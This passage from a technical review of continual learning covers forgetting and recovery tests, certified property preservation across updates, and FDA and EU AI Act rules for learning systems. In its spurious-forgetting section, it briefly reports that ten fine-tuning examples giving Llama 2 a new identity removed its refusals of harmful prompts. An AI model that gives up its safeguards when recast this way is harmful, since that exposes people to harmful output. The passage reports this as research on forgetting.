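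To find out whether the model still had the old facts, Zheng and colleagues took it at various points in its training on new people, trained it briefly on half of the old questions, and tested it on the other half. One person's birthday gives no clue to another's, so the model could answer the remaining questions only if it still had the facts. It got nearly all of them right after the first 150 steps of training on the new people, and 96% at the end. Without the brief training on old questions, its final accuracy was only about 20%.

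The lower figures come from counting an answer as correct if its first token (a word or part of a word) is right, while the recovery test requires the whole answer to match. The recovery test is stricter, so the difference in measures can't explain its high scores.

Zheng and colleagues call this spurious forgetting. In their account, the model keeps the knowledge but loses the ability to apply it to the task. They found a similar pattern in Llama 2. Its safety score on harmful prompts fell from 100% to 0% after training on ten examples that described it as having a different identity. Training on ten refusals brought the score back to about 99%.

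In *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) studied how the knowledge becomes hidden. They split the possible answers to each question into two groups and trained a model on old facts with answers from both. They then trained it only on new facts with answers from the second group. Recall of old facts with answers from the first group collapsed, partly recovered without replay, and then slowly declined.

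The collapse came mainly from a shift that affected all the old facts in the same way. Suppose a model gives the correct answer, "Boston", a score of 5, another city in the first group 3, and a city in the second group 2. If training adds 4 to every city in the second group, that last city scores 6 and the model gives the wrong answer, but "Boston" still scores higher than the other city in its own group. Subtracting the shift restores the right answer. When Palit and colleagues subtracted the average change from the model's outputs, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained. That decline came from changes specific to each fact, which no common correction can undo.

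In the pretrained model OLMo 2 1B, old facts recovered on their own when the new facts were about invented people with random attributes, but not when they were about real products. Removing the strongest direction of change from each weight update restored most of the old facts in both cases, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. Palit and colleagues tested only one pretrained model, and the two sets of new facts differed in other ways, so the cause of the difference in recovery is uncertain.

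A model with hidden knowledge still gives its users wrong answers, so a recovery test can't replace the ordinary score, but it indicates whether a brief repair might be enough. The same approach could show whether an update has erased robustness or only hidden it, by briefly retraining the model on half of the old images under attack and testing it on the other half. With images, however, training on one half also improves the model's performance on the other. The researcher would have to give the same brief training to a network that never learned the old task, and count only the difference between the two networks' scores as retained robustness.

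### Scores that come from the order of the data

When data arrive in a continuous stream, researchers often test the model on the next few examples before training on them. This score, called online accuracy, can be misleadingly high if consecutive examples often share a label. In *Rapid Adaptation in Online Continual Learning*, Hammoud, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) tested a "blind" classifier that ignores the image and repeats the previous label. On a stream of photographs of 10,788 landmarks, it was right 50% of the time, compared with 0.01% for random guessing. Consecutive photographs often show the same landmark, probably because people upload several pictures of a place together.

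Neural networks can exploit this too. The table compares networks trained on the most recent photographs with one trained on a random sample of all past photographs. Retention is the final model's accuracy on test images from the whole stream.

| Training | Online accuracy (%) | Retention (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Recent photographs, last layer only | 82 | 5 |
| Recent photographs, whole network | 78 | 7 |
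| Random past photographs, whole network | 34 | 42 |

Online accuracy alone would make the networks that remembered almost nothing seem the best at adapting. Hammoud and colleagues therefore propose near-future accuracy, which tests the model on examples slightly further ahead. They choose the shortest delay at which the blind classifier does no better than chance. This delay was 256 photographs for the landmarks and 16,384 for a larger stream of Flickr photographs labelled by location. On the landmarks, the networks that trained on recent photographs scored about 70 points lower on near-future accuracy than on online accuracy, and the one that trained on random past photographs now beat them.

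A medical model could benefit from the same kind of pattern if a clinic for one disease sent all its scans on the same morning. It would seem to have adapted well to the new scans, but could fail if the next patient had a different disease. Running the blind classifier takes almost no compute and needs only the labels.

### What a study should report

A study that claims an update method preserves robustness should report at least the following:

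- the clean and robust matrices, with the formula for each summary, the variation between runs, and the scores of a model trained on all the tasks together;
- the type, size and number of steps of each attack on the current model, including at least one attack that doesn't use gradients;
- the success rate of attacks saved from earlier versions, on one fixed set of images;
- accuracy at each level of corruption, and the final score of the worst task as well as the average;
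- the lowest accuracy on each old task during training, and how often the researchers checked, if the model is meant to stay in use while it learns;
- a recovery test, if the study claims that the model has lost or kept knowledge rather than accuracy;
- the blind classifier's score, if the data arrive as a stream.

A model that relies on a shortcut can score well in both matrices, so shortcuts need a separate test, such as the colour switch or the Einstellung Rigidity Index. The number of test cases also has to suit the decision that depends on the result.

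Computing the full robust matrix can take a lot of computation, since 20 tasks require 210 rounds of attacks. The diagonal and the last row require only 39 rounds and are enough to calculate the final average, the worst task and backward transfer.

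## Can an update be proved to keep a verified property?

A developer can prove that an update keeps a verified property if the network is small and the property is narrowly stated. The proof covers every input in a defined region, including those no one has tested. The developer can either prove the property again after each update or calculate in advance how far the weights can move without breaking it. Both methods protect only the property the developer wrote down, and preserving that property can also preserve the model's reliance on a shortcut.

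### Why a proof lapses when the weights change

A proof about a neural network applies to one set of weights. Suppose a network computes $wx - 1$, and its output must be positive for every $x$ from 0.9 to 1.1. With $w = 2$, the lowest output is 0.8, so the property holds. If an update lowers $w$ to 1, the output at $x = 0.9$ is −0.1, so the property no longer holds.

That calculation is a certificate over inputs, because it fixes the weights and covers a range of inputs. Proofs that a classifier resists perturbation usually take this form. A certificate over parameters fixes the inputs and covers a range of weights. If the input is fixed at $x = 1$, for example, the output is positive for every $w$ from 1.2 to 3, so an update from 2 to 1.5 needs no new proof. One certificate can also cover both ranges. With $x$ from 0.9 to 1.1 and $w$ from 1.5 to 2.5, the lowest output is 0.35, which is still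 positive.

### Interval bound propagation

Real networks have too many weights for such a direct calculation. Interval bound propagation (IBP) instead computes a lower and an upper bound for every unit, one layer at a time. Suppose a layer multiplies its inputs by a matrix $W$ and adds $b$. If the inputs have midpoints $\mu$ and can vary by $r$ either way, the outputs have midpoints $\mu'$ and can vary by $r'$:

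$$\mu' = W\mu + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r,$$

where $|W|$ is $W$ without its minus signs. A unit with weights 2 and −3, whose inputs can each vary by 0.1, has an output that can vary by 0.5. If the weights can also vary, by $R$, the outputs can vary by

$$r' = |W|\,r + R\,|\mu| + R\,r,$$

plus any variation in $b$. Common activation functions never decrease as their input rises, so applying them to the two bounds gives the bounds for the next layer.

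The bounds certify a classifier's answer if the lowest possible score of the correct class is above the highest possible score of every other class. Calculating the bounds with intervals for the weights takes at most about four times as much computation as running the network normally.

IBP's bounds always contain every possible output, but they can be much too wide. Suppose two units both output $x$, which lies between 0 and 1, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but IBP gives a range from −1 to 1 because it treats the two units as independent. Such errors build up in deep and wide networks, so a property may still hold when IBP fails to certify it.

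### Proving the property again

Pham and Sun (2024), in *Certified Continual Learning for Neural Network Regression*, attach a certificate to the network for each property it should keep. The certificate contains an interval for every neuron. The intervals in one layer guarantee those in the next, and the intervals in the last layer guarantee the property. Their method uses the certificates throughout an update:

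1. It samples up to ten inputs from the range that each certificate covers, labels them with the old network, and adds them to the new training data.
2. During training, it penalises the network if one of these inputs pushes a neuron outside its interval.
3. It checks the certificates and runs a verification program again for any that have failed.
4. If the verification fails too, it widens some of the intervals as far as the property allows and adjusts biases until the neurons fit their intervals.

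The last step chooses each neuron's bias. Suppose a neuron must stay between 1 and 4, and the sum of its weighted inputs now ranges from 2.5 to 4.5. Any bias from −1.5 to −0.5 keeps the neuron within its interval, and the method picks the middle value, −1. If the sum covered a range wider than 3, no bias would work.

Pham and Sun prove that every certificate left at the end is valid, but not that any will be left, so the developer has no guarantee before the update.

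They tested the method on image networks for digits and CIFAR-10, and on 42 small networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. Each aircraft network had to avoid answering "no conflict" in a certain range of situations. For each of 25 chosen images, the image networks had to give the same answer to all nearby inputs. The table shows how many properties still held after one update, followed by accuracy.

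| Training | Digits (25 properties) | CIFAR-10 (25) | Aircraft (42) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0; 46.9% | 0; 37.0% | 37; 89.3% |
| With sampled inputs only | 25; 75.3% | 25; 29.6% | 41; 89.5% |
| Full method | 25; 74.7% | 25; 33.0% | 42; 89.4% |
| With 20% of the old data | 23; 93.0% | 4; 46.8% | 42; 90.8% |
| Full method and 20% of the old data | 25; 93.2% | 25; 39.8% | 42; 90.7% |

The sampled inputs did most of the work, and only one network needed the bias adjustment. That network's accuracy fell from 86.2% to 85.2%.

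The CIFAR-10 certificates cover only very small changes, up to 0.001 in each pixel value. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this is about a quarter of one step in an 8-bit image, so the certified region around an image contains no other 8-bit image. The digit certificates allow changes of up to 0.01, or about two and a half steps.

Keeping every certificate also didn't prevent catastrophic forgetting. In another test, a network learned the ten digits in five pairs, with certificates for 25 images of 0 and 1. All 25 certificates survived the four updates, but the final network misclassified every test image of the digits 2 to 7. Storing a fifth of the old data raised the network's overall accuracy from 34.2% to 89.5%.

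### Certified resistance to perturbation

*SHIELD* (Krukowski, Gorczyca and colleagues, 2025) makes certification part of training. It uses a hypernetwork, a network that produces the weights of another network. For each task, the method stores a short list of numbers from which the hypernetwork produces a classifier. A penalty discourages changes in the classifiers for old tasks, so the method needs no replay buffer.

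Each classifier trains on small regions around images instead of single points, with a loss based on the worst outputs that IBP allows. A further technique, Interval MixUp, trains on blends of two images, with smaller regions around more even blends. For a blend with proportions $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$, the usual radius $\varepsilon$ becomes $|2\lambda - 1|\,\varepsilon$, which is zero for an equal blend.

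Krukowski and colleagues also state a theorem about updates. Let $M$ be the certified margin, meaning the lowest possible score of the correct class minus the highest possible score of any other. They claim that an image keeps its certificate if the update changes none of its scores by more than $M/2$.

As stated, this condition is not sufficient, because it measures the change only at the original image, while the certificate covers a region around it. Suppose the correct class has a score of $1 + wx$, the other class always scores 0, and the input is $x = 0$ with perturbations of up to 0.1. With $w = 0$, the margin is 1 at every $x$. Updating $w$ to 20 doesn't change either score at $x = 0$, so the update meets the condition. But at $x = -0.1$ the correct class scores −1, so the classifier picks the wrong class.

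A valid condition would have to limit how much the bounds change over the whole region. Checking it would require the old images, which SHIELD doesn't store. The penalty on changes is also only a soft constraint. SHIELD can therefore produce classifiers with certified resistance, but it can't guarantee in advance that an update will preserve that resistance.

SHIELD's measured accuracy under attack is high. The table compares SHIELD, including Interval MixUp, with the Double Gradient Projection method of Ru and colleagues. Both methods are given the task that each image belongs to.

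| Dataset and method | Clean (%) | FGSM (%) | PGD (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split CIFAR-100: projection | 67.2 | 48.0 | 39.2 | 36.6 |
| SHIELD | 67.45 | 46.48 | 62.39 | 63.08 |
| Split miniImageNet: projection | 44.8 | 35.5 | 33.8 | 32.1 |
| SHIELD | 62.67 | 54.1 | 58.47 | 57.9 |

These accuracies were measured under particular attacks and are not certified. FGSM lowered SHIELD's accuracy more than PGD did, so SHIELD fails one of Cairns and colleagues' checks for gradient obfuscation. Krukowski and colleagues attribute this result to a difference between the perturbation sizes in training and testing. They also report that certified accuracy was close to ordinary accuracy with Interval MixUp, but the intervals were small. On Split CIFAR-100, the training radius was 0.005, a little over one step in 8-bit pixel value if values are scaled from 0 to 1.

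The forgetting scores also need care because they may be in different units. SHIELD's backward transfer on Split CIFAR-100 is listed as −0.41 and the projection method's as −0.13. If SHIELD's score were a fraction, its average accuracy on the earlier tasks when it first learned them would have been at least 104.8%, which is impossible. The score is probably in percentage points, which would mean that SHIELD forgot almost nothing.

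### A safe region for the weights

A certificate over parameters can give a guarantee before the new data exist. InterContiNet (Wołczyk and colleagues, 2022) was an early method of this kind. It starts with a wide interval for each weight and shrinks the intervals until every network inside them is accurate enough on the old task. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), who developed a competing method, report in *Provably Safe Model Updates* that the intervals can collapse and that the procedure is numerically unstable. They point out that InterContiNet's experiments used values from 1,000 down to $10^{-20}$ for a single learning rate.

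Their own method looks for the largest safe region. Let $\theta$ be the current weights, and let $\phi$ be 1 when a network gets an example wrong and 0 when it gets it right. A connected region $T$ containing $\theta$ is safe if

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\phi(\theta', x, y)\big] \le \delta \quad \text{for every } \theta' \in T,$$

where the average is over the old data and $\delta$ is the highest acceptable error rate. The current weights alone form a safe region if they meet the requirement, but such a region allows no learning. A larger region that contains a smaller one can only improve the best result available on the new task, so Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues try to maximise its size.

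Finding the largest region of any shape is intractable, so they use a box, which gives each weight a lower limit $L_i$ and an upper limit $U_i$:

1. Start with a box around the trained weights.
2. Use IBP to find a lower bound on the old-task accuracy of every network in the box.
3. Widen the box, with a penalty that grows if the bound falls below the required accuracy. This step uses a smooth substitute for accuracy, because accuracy itself gives no useful gradient.
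4. Save several boxes along the way and certify each one with the real accuracy.
5. Train on the new data, and after each step move any weight that has left the box back to the nearest limit.

The last step is called projection. For each weight it computes

$$\Pi(\theta)_i = \min\big(\max(\theta_i, L_i),\, U_i\big).$$

With limits of 0.5 and 1.5, a proposed weight of 2 becomes 1.5. The guarantee holds for any training algorithm and any new data, including data chosen to cause damage, because the weights always stay within their limits.

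In one test, the box kept growing for 1,000 steps, but boxes from early in the process gave the best results on the next task. The procedure enlarged the box mainly by widening the limits on weights that had little effect on the output, while the weights needed for the next task stayed almost fixed.

### Several tasks and a finite sample

Each task a model learns gets its own box, and the weights must stay in the intersection of all the boxes. Suppose the first task allows a weight to range from 0.5 to 1.5. Training on the second task moves it to 1.4, and the box around the new model allows 1.2 to 1.9. The weight must then stay between 1.2 and 1.5. Each further task can shrink this range but never widen it.

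A replay buffer lets the developer compute a new box around the current weights, using stored examples from all the old tasks. This box may extend beyond the old intersection and still meet every requirement. However, the certificate then depends on how well the stored examples represent the old tasks.

To turn accuracy on a sample into a statement about the whole population, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality. For $N$ independent examples, the true error rate exceeds the sample's error rate by no more than

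$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\beta)}{2N}}$$

with a probability of at least $1-\beta$. For 95% confidence, this is 8.7 percentage points with 200 examples, 3.9 with 1,000 and 1.2 with 10,000. If IBP certifies 90% accuracy on 1,000 examples, the developer can claim about 86% for the population.

This calculation assumes that the examples are independent of the box. If the developer uses the same examples to enlarge the box and to certify it, the box can overfit them, as a network can overfit its training data. The method is described as using held-out data, but its pseudocode uses the same dataset to train the network and to compute the box. Shaping the box with one sample and certifying it with a fresh one would be safer. A developer who certifies several boxes and then chooses among them also needs a stricter $\beta$ for each.

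The examples must also come from the population that the guarantee covers. A certificate based on Siemens scans gives no guarantee for scans from a GE machine.

### Safe actions in a grid world

In *SAFEADAPT*, Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026) apply the same kind of box to reinforcement learning. Instead of using a sample, they list every state in which some action could lead directly to danger. They call the safe region a Rashomon set. In Frozen Lake, one of their test environments, an agent crosses a grid to a goal without falling through holes in the ice.

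For each listed state, the developer marks which actions are safe. The agent always takes its most probable action, so the proof has to show that this action is safe for every set of weights in the box. If a state has $m$ safe actions, it is enough that their combined probability exceeds

$$\frac{m}{m+1}.$$

At least one safe action then has a probability above $1/(m+1)$, and the unsafe actions together total less than $1/(m+1)$. With two safe actions, the threshold is two-thirds. Below it, the most probable action may be unsafe. If the safe actions have probabilities of 0.38 and 0.23 and the unsafe one has 0.39, the agent takes the unsafe action even though the safe ones total 0.61.

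The guarantee requires a finite set of states and actions, at least one safe action in every listed state, and an original policy that already passes the test. It covers only the old task, and it doesn't ensure that the agent reaches its goal. For example, an agent could avoid every hole by walking into a wall forever.

Anisimov and colleagues trained agents on one lake and then on another with the holes in different places. These are the results for a 4×4 grid after the update, over ten runs:

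| Update | Listed states with a safe choice (%) | Old lake: runs without a fall (%) | Old lake: runs that reached the goal (%) | New lake: runs that reached the goal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 88 | 10 | 0 | 100 |
| EWC | 94 | 60 | 30 | 100 |
| SafeAdapt | 100 | 100 | 90 | 100 |

A policy can choose safely in 94% of the dangerous states and still fall in 40% of runs, because one bad choice on the agent's route is enough to cause a fall. The experiments used only one strength for EWC's penalty, so a stronger penalty might have prevented more of the falls. But EWC can't guarantee that the policy stays safe, since a large enough reward on the new task can always outweigh the penalty.

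In a second game, with poisoned apples instead of holes, none of the updated agents ate one on the old task, even without a certificate. Agents updated with ordinary training or EWC would still have made unsafe choices in some states they didn't visit.

The Frozen Lake agent also receives the task's number as part of its input, and the certificate covers only states with the old task's number. If the system gives the agent the wrong number, the guarantee doesn't apply. The method has no second mechanism to catch such an error, unlike a shield, which blocks unsafe actions while the system runs.

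### How a certificate can protect a shortcut

The following example shows how a valid certificate can stop a model from abandoning a shortcut. A linear classifier computes the score

$$w_1x_1 + w_2x_2,$$

and a positive score means "disease". The feature $x_1$ is a weak but genuine sign of disease, and $x_2$ is a mark that appears on the scans of sick patients at one hospital. The model must give a positive score for the old input $(0.2, 1)$.

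The developer certifies every model with both weights between 0.5 and 1.5. The lowest score in this box is $0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times 1 = 0.6$, so the certificate is valid.

At a second hospital, the mark has the opposite meaning, and the same patient's input is $(0.2, -1)$. The highest score in the box is now $1.5 \times 0.2 - 0.5 \times 1 = -0.2$, so every certified model misses the disease.

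Training on data from the second hospital might produce the weights $(2, 0.1)$, which rely mostly on the genuine sign. With these weights, the model scores 0.5 on the old input and 0.3 on the new one, so it is right on both. But the weights are outside the box, and projection changes them to $(1.5, 0.5)$, which gives scores of 0.8 on the old input and −0.2 on the new one. The projected model is therefore wrong on the new input, even though the certificate still holds.

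A certificate guarantees that an update keeps the stated property on the stated data, and here the easiest way to satisfy that property was to use the shortcut. Lee and colleagues found that early shortcuts lasted longer when training settings favoured stability. Projection is an extreme form of stability, because a weight cannot move beyond its limit however much evidence the new data provides.

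A larger box would help in this example. If $w_1$ ranges from 0.5 to 2.5 and $w_2$ from 0.05 to 1.5, the lowest score on the old input is still positive, at 0.15, and the box contains the better update. This is a good reason to look for large regions. But the box also contains many models that rely on the mark, so keeping an update inside it doesn't guarantee the correction.

Sometimes no region can permit the correction, because a model can meet the requirement only by using the shortcut. Suppose the mark gives the right answer for 99% of patients at the first hospital, and the genuine sign gives it for 90%. If the certificate requires 95% accuracy on that hospital's data, it excludes every model that uses the genuine sign alone. The developer would have to accept lower accuracy on the old data to remove the shortcut.

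### Stating what must not matter

The developer can add the shifted input to the specification and require a positive score on both $(0.2, 1)$ and $(0.2, -1)$. A model with weights $(1, 1)$ then scores −0.8 on the second input and fails, so no safe region exists around it. This failure reveals the shortcut before the developer certifies the model. The corrected weights $(2, 0.1)$ lie in a box with $w_1$ from 1.5 to 2.5 and $w_2$ from −0.2 to 0.2. The lowest score in this box is 0.1 on both inputs, so no model in it depends on the mark for its answer to this patient.

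Pham and Sun's fairness property has the same form. It requires a network that predicts a person's income to give the same answer for two people who differ only in gender. A hospital could similarly require a network to give the same diagnosis for two scans that differ only in the mark. Pham and Sun's experiment is weak evidence that their method is needed to preserve such properties, since all ten fairness properties also held after ordinary retraining.

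For images, someone has to create the second scan of each pair, and poor editing can itself introduce a distribution shift, as the black squares did in Gu and Shi's test. The specification also won't cover a shortcut that nobody suspects. SafeAdapt lists every dangerous state, so it doesn't depend on which states happen to be sampled, but someone still has to mark the right actions as unsafe.

One could also argue that a safety certificate should block large changes until a person has reviewed them. In that case, the system shouldn't silently replace a proposed update with its projection. In the example, projection moved the weights by 0.5 and 0.4, a large part of the proposed change. The system could measure this distance and alert the developer when it is large. The developer could then test the original proposal and, if it is better, write a new specification and compute a new region.

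### Plasticity and scale

The guarantees limit what a model can learn. On the digits, a network with an ordinary safe box reached only 20% accuracy on its second task. When Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues used a small sample of the second task to decide which weights to leave free, accuracy rose to 73%, with a standard deviation of 18 points. Without that sample, freezing the weights that mattered most for the old task gave at most 39%. A hospital could collect such a sample if it knew which scanner it would buy, but no sample would be available before an unexpected change.

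Methods with a guarantee also performed worse in other experiments. On the largest frozen lake, an 8×8 grid, SafeAdapt's agent reached the new goal in 88% of runs, compared with 100% for the methods without a guarantee. When Pham and Sun's network learned CIFAR-10 in five tasks with a fifth of the old data, their method preserved all 25 properties and reached 33.8% accuracy. The same training without certificates preserved only 8 properties but reached 45.8% accuracy.

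The networks have also been small, or the updates have changed only a small part of them.

| Study | What the updates could change | When the guarantee is available |
|---|---|---|
| Pham and Sun | Networks with up to six hidden layers, or three wider ones of up to 500 neurons | After the update |
| Krukowski and colleagues | Networks of up to 18 layers, through the hypernetwork | After checking the old images again |
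| Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues | A network with two convolutional layers, or a classifier on top of a frozen network | Before the update |
| Anisimov and colleagues | Networks with two hidden layers of 64 or 256 units | Before the update |

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues also worked with large language models, but trained only a linear layer on the models' frozen outputs. They say the method can in principle handle models of any size. In a deep network, however, a small range for each weight can produce a wide range of outputs. If ten layers each multiply a number by a weight between 0.9 and 1.1, an input of 1 can produce any output from 0.35 to 2.59. IBP's errors widen the bounds further. The method therefore tends to leave the early layers nearly frozen, which may be the ones that need to change for a new scanner.

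Computing time is a smaller obstacle for networks of this size. Learning two digit tasks took 43 seconds with the safe box, 70 with InterContiNet and 16 with ordinary training.

A developer who still has the old test data may not need a safe region. Testing one finished model on 1,000 fresh examples gives the same 3.9-point margin from Hoeffding's inequality, without the loose bounds that come from covering every model in the region. The region is worth computing mainly when the old data will no longer be available, or when a system updates itself too often for anyone to test each version.

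## What do regulators and standards require of a system that keeps learning?

Regulators care more about when an update takes effect than about how the model learns. Most of their rules are written for frozen models. The developer trains, tests and gets approval for one version, then does the same for the next. A model that keeps learning in use is harder to regulate because a patient or passenger may encounter a version that nobody has tested.

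Continual learning can happen in both cases. A company that retrains its model on each new scanner's images and releases a new frozen version twice a year is still doing continual learning, with the same risk of forgetting.

### Change plans for medical devices

In the US, a medical device manufacturer generally needs new authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. Retraining a model can be such a change. A law of December 2022 created an alternative, the predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer submits the plan with the device, and if FDA authorises both, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without another submission. The plan is optional, according to FDA's webinar *Final Guidance* (2025).

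The agency's advice on writing a plan is in FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024). A new edition, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), came out eight months later and keeps the same three parts:

- The description of modifications lists each planned change and the performance the device should have afterwards.
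- The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it, with the pass criteria fixed in advance.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together.

The advice is not binding, and a manufacturer can propose another approach that satisfies the law. In the 2024 edition, FDA recommends limiting changes to a small number of specific ones that the manufacturer can test. Suitable changes include retraining to improve accuracy, accepting images from other makes of scanner, and improving performance for a group of patients the device already covers. The changes must keep the device within its intended use.

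A planned change avoids a new submission only if it is in the description and the manufacturer makes it according to the protocol. FDA illustrates this with invented devices, including these four:

| Device | Change allowed under the plan | Change that needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive-care monitor | Fewer false alarms, with sensitivity within a set margin | Predicting that a patient will become unstable |
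| Skin-lesion software | Use on two more smartphones with adequate cameras | Use with a heat-sensing camera, or by patients themselves |
| Feeding-tube X-ray software | Higher sensitivity, and use with more X-ray machines | Detecting a collapsed lung |
| Ventilator software | Retraining for patients with one condition | The same retraining, tested against a different reference standard |

The ventilator example shows how strict the second condition is. The plan included the retraining, but the manufacturer still needed a new submission because it could not use the reference standard in its protocol, meaning the method for deciding what the right answer was.

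If an update fails its tests, the manufacturer must record the failure and not implement the update. It may repeat the tests if it traces the failure to something unrelated to the plan. Departing from an authorised plan would generally make the device legally "adulterated" and "misbranded", which allows FDA to seize it or seek an injunction. Changing the plan generally requires a new submission.

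### Comparing an update with earlier versions

The FDA recommends testing each update against both the original device and the most recent version. Suppose a device starts with a sensitivity of 92%, and its plan lets each update score up to 1 point below the previous version. Ten updates that each lose 0.8 points would all pass, and sensitivity would fall to 84%. If each update also had to score no more than 1 point below the original device, the second would fail, because the total loss would be 1.6 points.

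Comparing updates only with the original can let through an update that undoes earlier improvements. If early updates raised sensitivity from 92% to 96%, a later one that brought it back to 92% would still pass.

The manufacturer should also show that an update preserves performance it wasn't meant to change. This is a test for forgetting, although FDA doesn't call it that. In Perkonigg and colleagues' heart-scan experiment, continued training lowered the network's score on GE images by 0.037. That update would have failed under a plan that allowed a loss of 0.02 on GE images, but passed under one that allowed 0.05. FDA doesn't set a general margin. The manufacturer proposes one, and the agency reviews it with the rest of the plan.

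In the feeding-tube example, the updated software does equally well on new and old X-ray machines, but that alone doesn't rule out forgetting. Sensitivity on the old machines could have fallen from 90% to 85%, matching 85% on the new ones. Comparing the old and updated software separately on each type of machine would reveal the loss. FDA suggests something similar when it asks which subgroups need their own evaluation and gives image acquisition protocols as an example.

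The test data should be independent of the training data and generally come from several other sites. Developers shouldn't have access to the test data while they work on the model. FDA also asks manufacturers that reuse test data how they will avoid learning too much from the results. If a developer tests many retrained versions on the same images and keeps the best one, that version's score will be partly due to luck.

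A manufacturer can bring a new product to market by showing that it is substantially equivalent to an existing device. If the existing device has a change plan, the manufacturer must compare its product with the version from before any changes under the plan, unless FDA has cleared a modified version in a later submission. This rule prevents a version that FDA never reviewed directly from becoming the standard for the next product.

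### Updates without human review

The FDA's advice also covers software that updates its own model, which the agency calls "continuous learning". The agency doesn't prohibit this, but says that automatic updates add complexity and that it will consider the risks and benefits of each device. It suggests that manufacturers limit what an automatic update can change and discuss their plans with the agency before submitting an application.

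A safe parameter region could be one such boundary, although the FDA's advice doesn't mention the technique. A simpler boundary is an automatic test that every update must pass before it takes effect.

The more updates an automatic test checks, the more likely it is to pass at least one unsafe update. If each unsafe update has an independent 5% chance of passing, the probability that at least one of 20 passes is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64%. A pass mark that is strict enough for two releases a year may therefore be too lenient for nightly releases.

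The plan must also state whether every device will get the same update or hospitals will have different versions. Local updates multiply the testing needed, because good results for one hospital's version are only indirect evidence about another's. A small hospital may also have too few patients with a rare disease to test its own version properly.

In practice, manufacturers have mostly used change plans to move from one frozen version to the next. Healthcare Dive, a trade publication, described the AI devices on the market at the time of the December 2024 guidance as "locked". It also reported that FDA had already authorised change plans through all three of its main approval routes.

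The manufacturer remains responsible for the device after an update. FDA asks how the manufacturer will track harm by version, detect worse performance in particular groups of patients, and decide when to return to an earlier version. According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025), the August 2025 edition likewise calls for monitoring triggers and rollback plans. All changes must go through the manufacturer's quality system, under rules that have followed the international standard ISO 13485 since February 2026.

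Generative AI may not fit this scheme as well. On August 18, 2026, FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to regulate medical devices that use it. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) stresses that the agency's discussion paper is not even draft guidance. The discussion paper raises the possibility that these devices will keep adjusting after release, and that manufacturers would need to monitor the underlying general-purpose model as well as their own. If another company supplies and updates that model, the device could change without its manufacturer doing anything, but a change plan assumes that the manufacturer decides when to make each change.

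More guidance is likely. Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that AI is among the FDA's guidance priorities for fiscal 2027. Medmarc's *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026) describes an effort by the International Medical Device Regulators Forum to harmonise rules on software change plans across countries.

### The EU's AI Act

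The EU's AI Act of 2024 covers systems that learn after release. Its definition of an AI system includes those that may show "adaptiveness after deployment" (quoted in Springlex's *Article 72 Post-market monitoring by providers and post-market monitoring plan*). The Act places its strictest duties on high-risk systems, which include AI in certain regulated products and AI for listed uses such as hiring and policing.

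Those duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amending law postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. If these systems continue to learn, their developers must also eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of "feedback loops", in which a system's biased outputs influence its future inputs.

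In an invented example, a model chooses which patients get a follow-up scan. In a group that includes 100 people with a disease, it picks 80 of them. Nobody scans the other 20, so the hospital's records list them as healthy. The next model trains on those records and learns to find 80% of the kinds of patients recorded as ill. In a similar group, it finds only 64 of the 100, and the model after that finds 51. A test set built from the hospital's records would show a sensitivity of 80% every time. To detect the decline, the hospital would have to scan a random sample of the patients the model didn't choose.

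A provider must repeat the conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements, after a "substantial modification". A change is substantial if it alters the system's intended purpose, or if it affects the system's compliance and the provider did not plan it in the initial assessment. Under Article 43(4), a change to a learning system or its performance is not substantial if the provider determined it in advance and described it in the technical documentation.

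This is close to FDA's approach, but it is hard to determine in advance how a model that can forget will perform. Suppose a provider documents that sensitivity will stay between 88% and 95%, and continued training lowers it to 84%. The system is now outside its planned range, although nobody decided to change it. If 84% is too low to meet the Act's requirements, the drop would most naturally count as a substantial modification.

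The provider would find out how the system performs after release only by measuring it. Article 72 of the EU AI Act therefore requires a monitoring plan as part of the technical documentation. The European Commission's *Recital 155* says monitoring should help providers deal more quickly with risks from systems that continue to learn.

The EU and the US differ more on who reviews the planned changes. The FDA reviews a change plan before the manufacturer can use it. Under the AI Act, providers of most systems for the listed uses do their own conformity assessment, so no outside body has to approve their planned changes first. But many regulated products do need an outside assessment.

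Article 15 also requires measures, where appropriate, against adversarial examples and data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the training data. Poisoning is a particular danger for a system that learns in operation, because anyone who can give it inputs may be able to influence its training. The Act doesn't specify an attack or a perturbation size for testing. The choice of attack can greatly affect measured robustness, since Bai and colleagues' network looked more than twice as robust under PGD as under AutoAttack.

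### Aviation

Only a few of the EU AI Act's articles apply directly to high-risk systems in aircraft, cars and other products covered by certain older EU laws, according to the copy of the Act published by ETO. Instead, EU authorities must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when they write rules for those sectors.

In response, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), the proposal covers systems that assist people and systems that work with them. It includes supervised learning, from labelled examples, and unsupervised learning, from unlabelled ones. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

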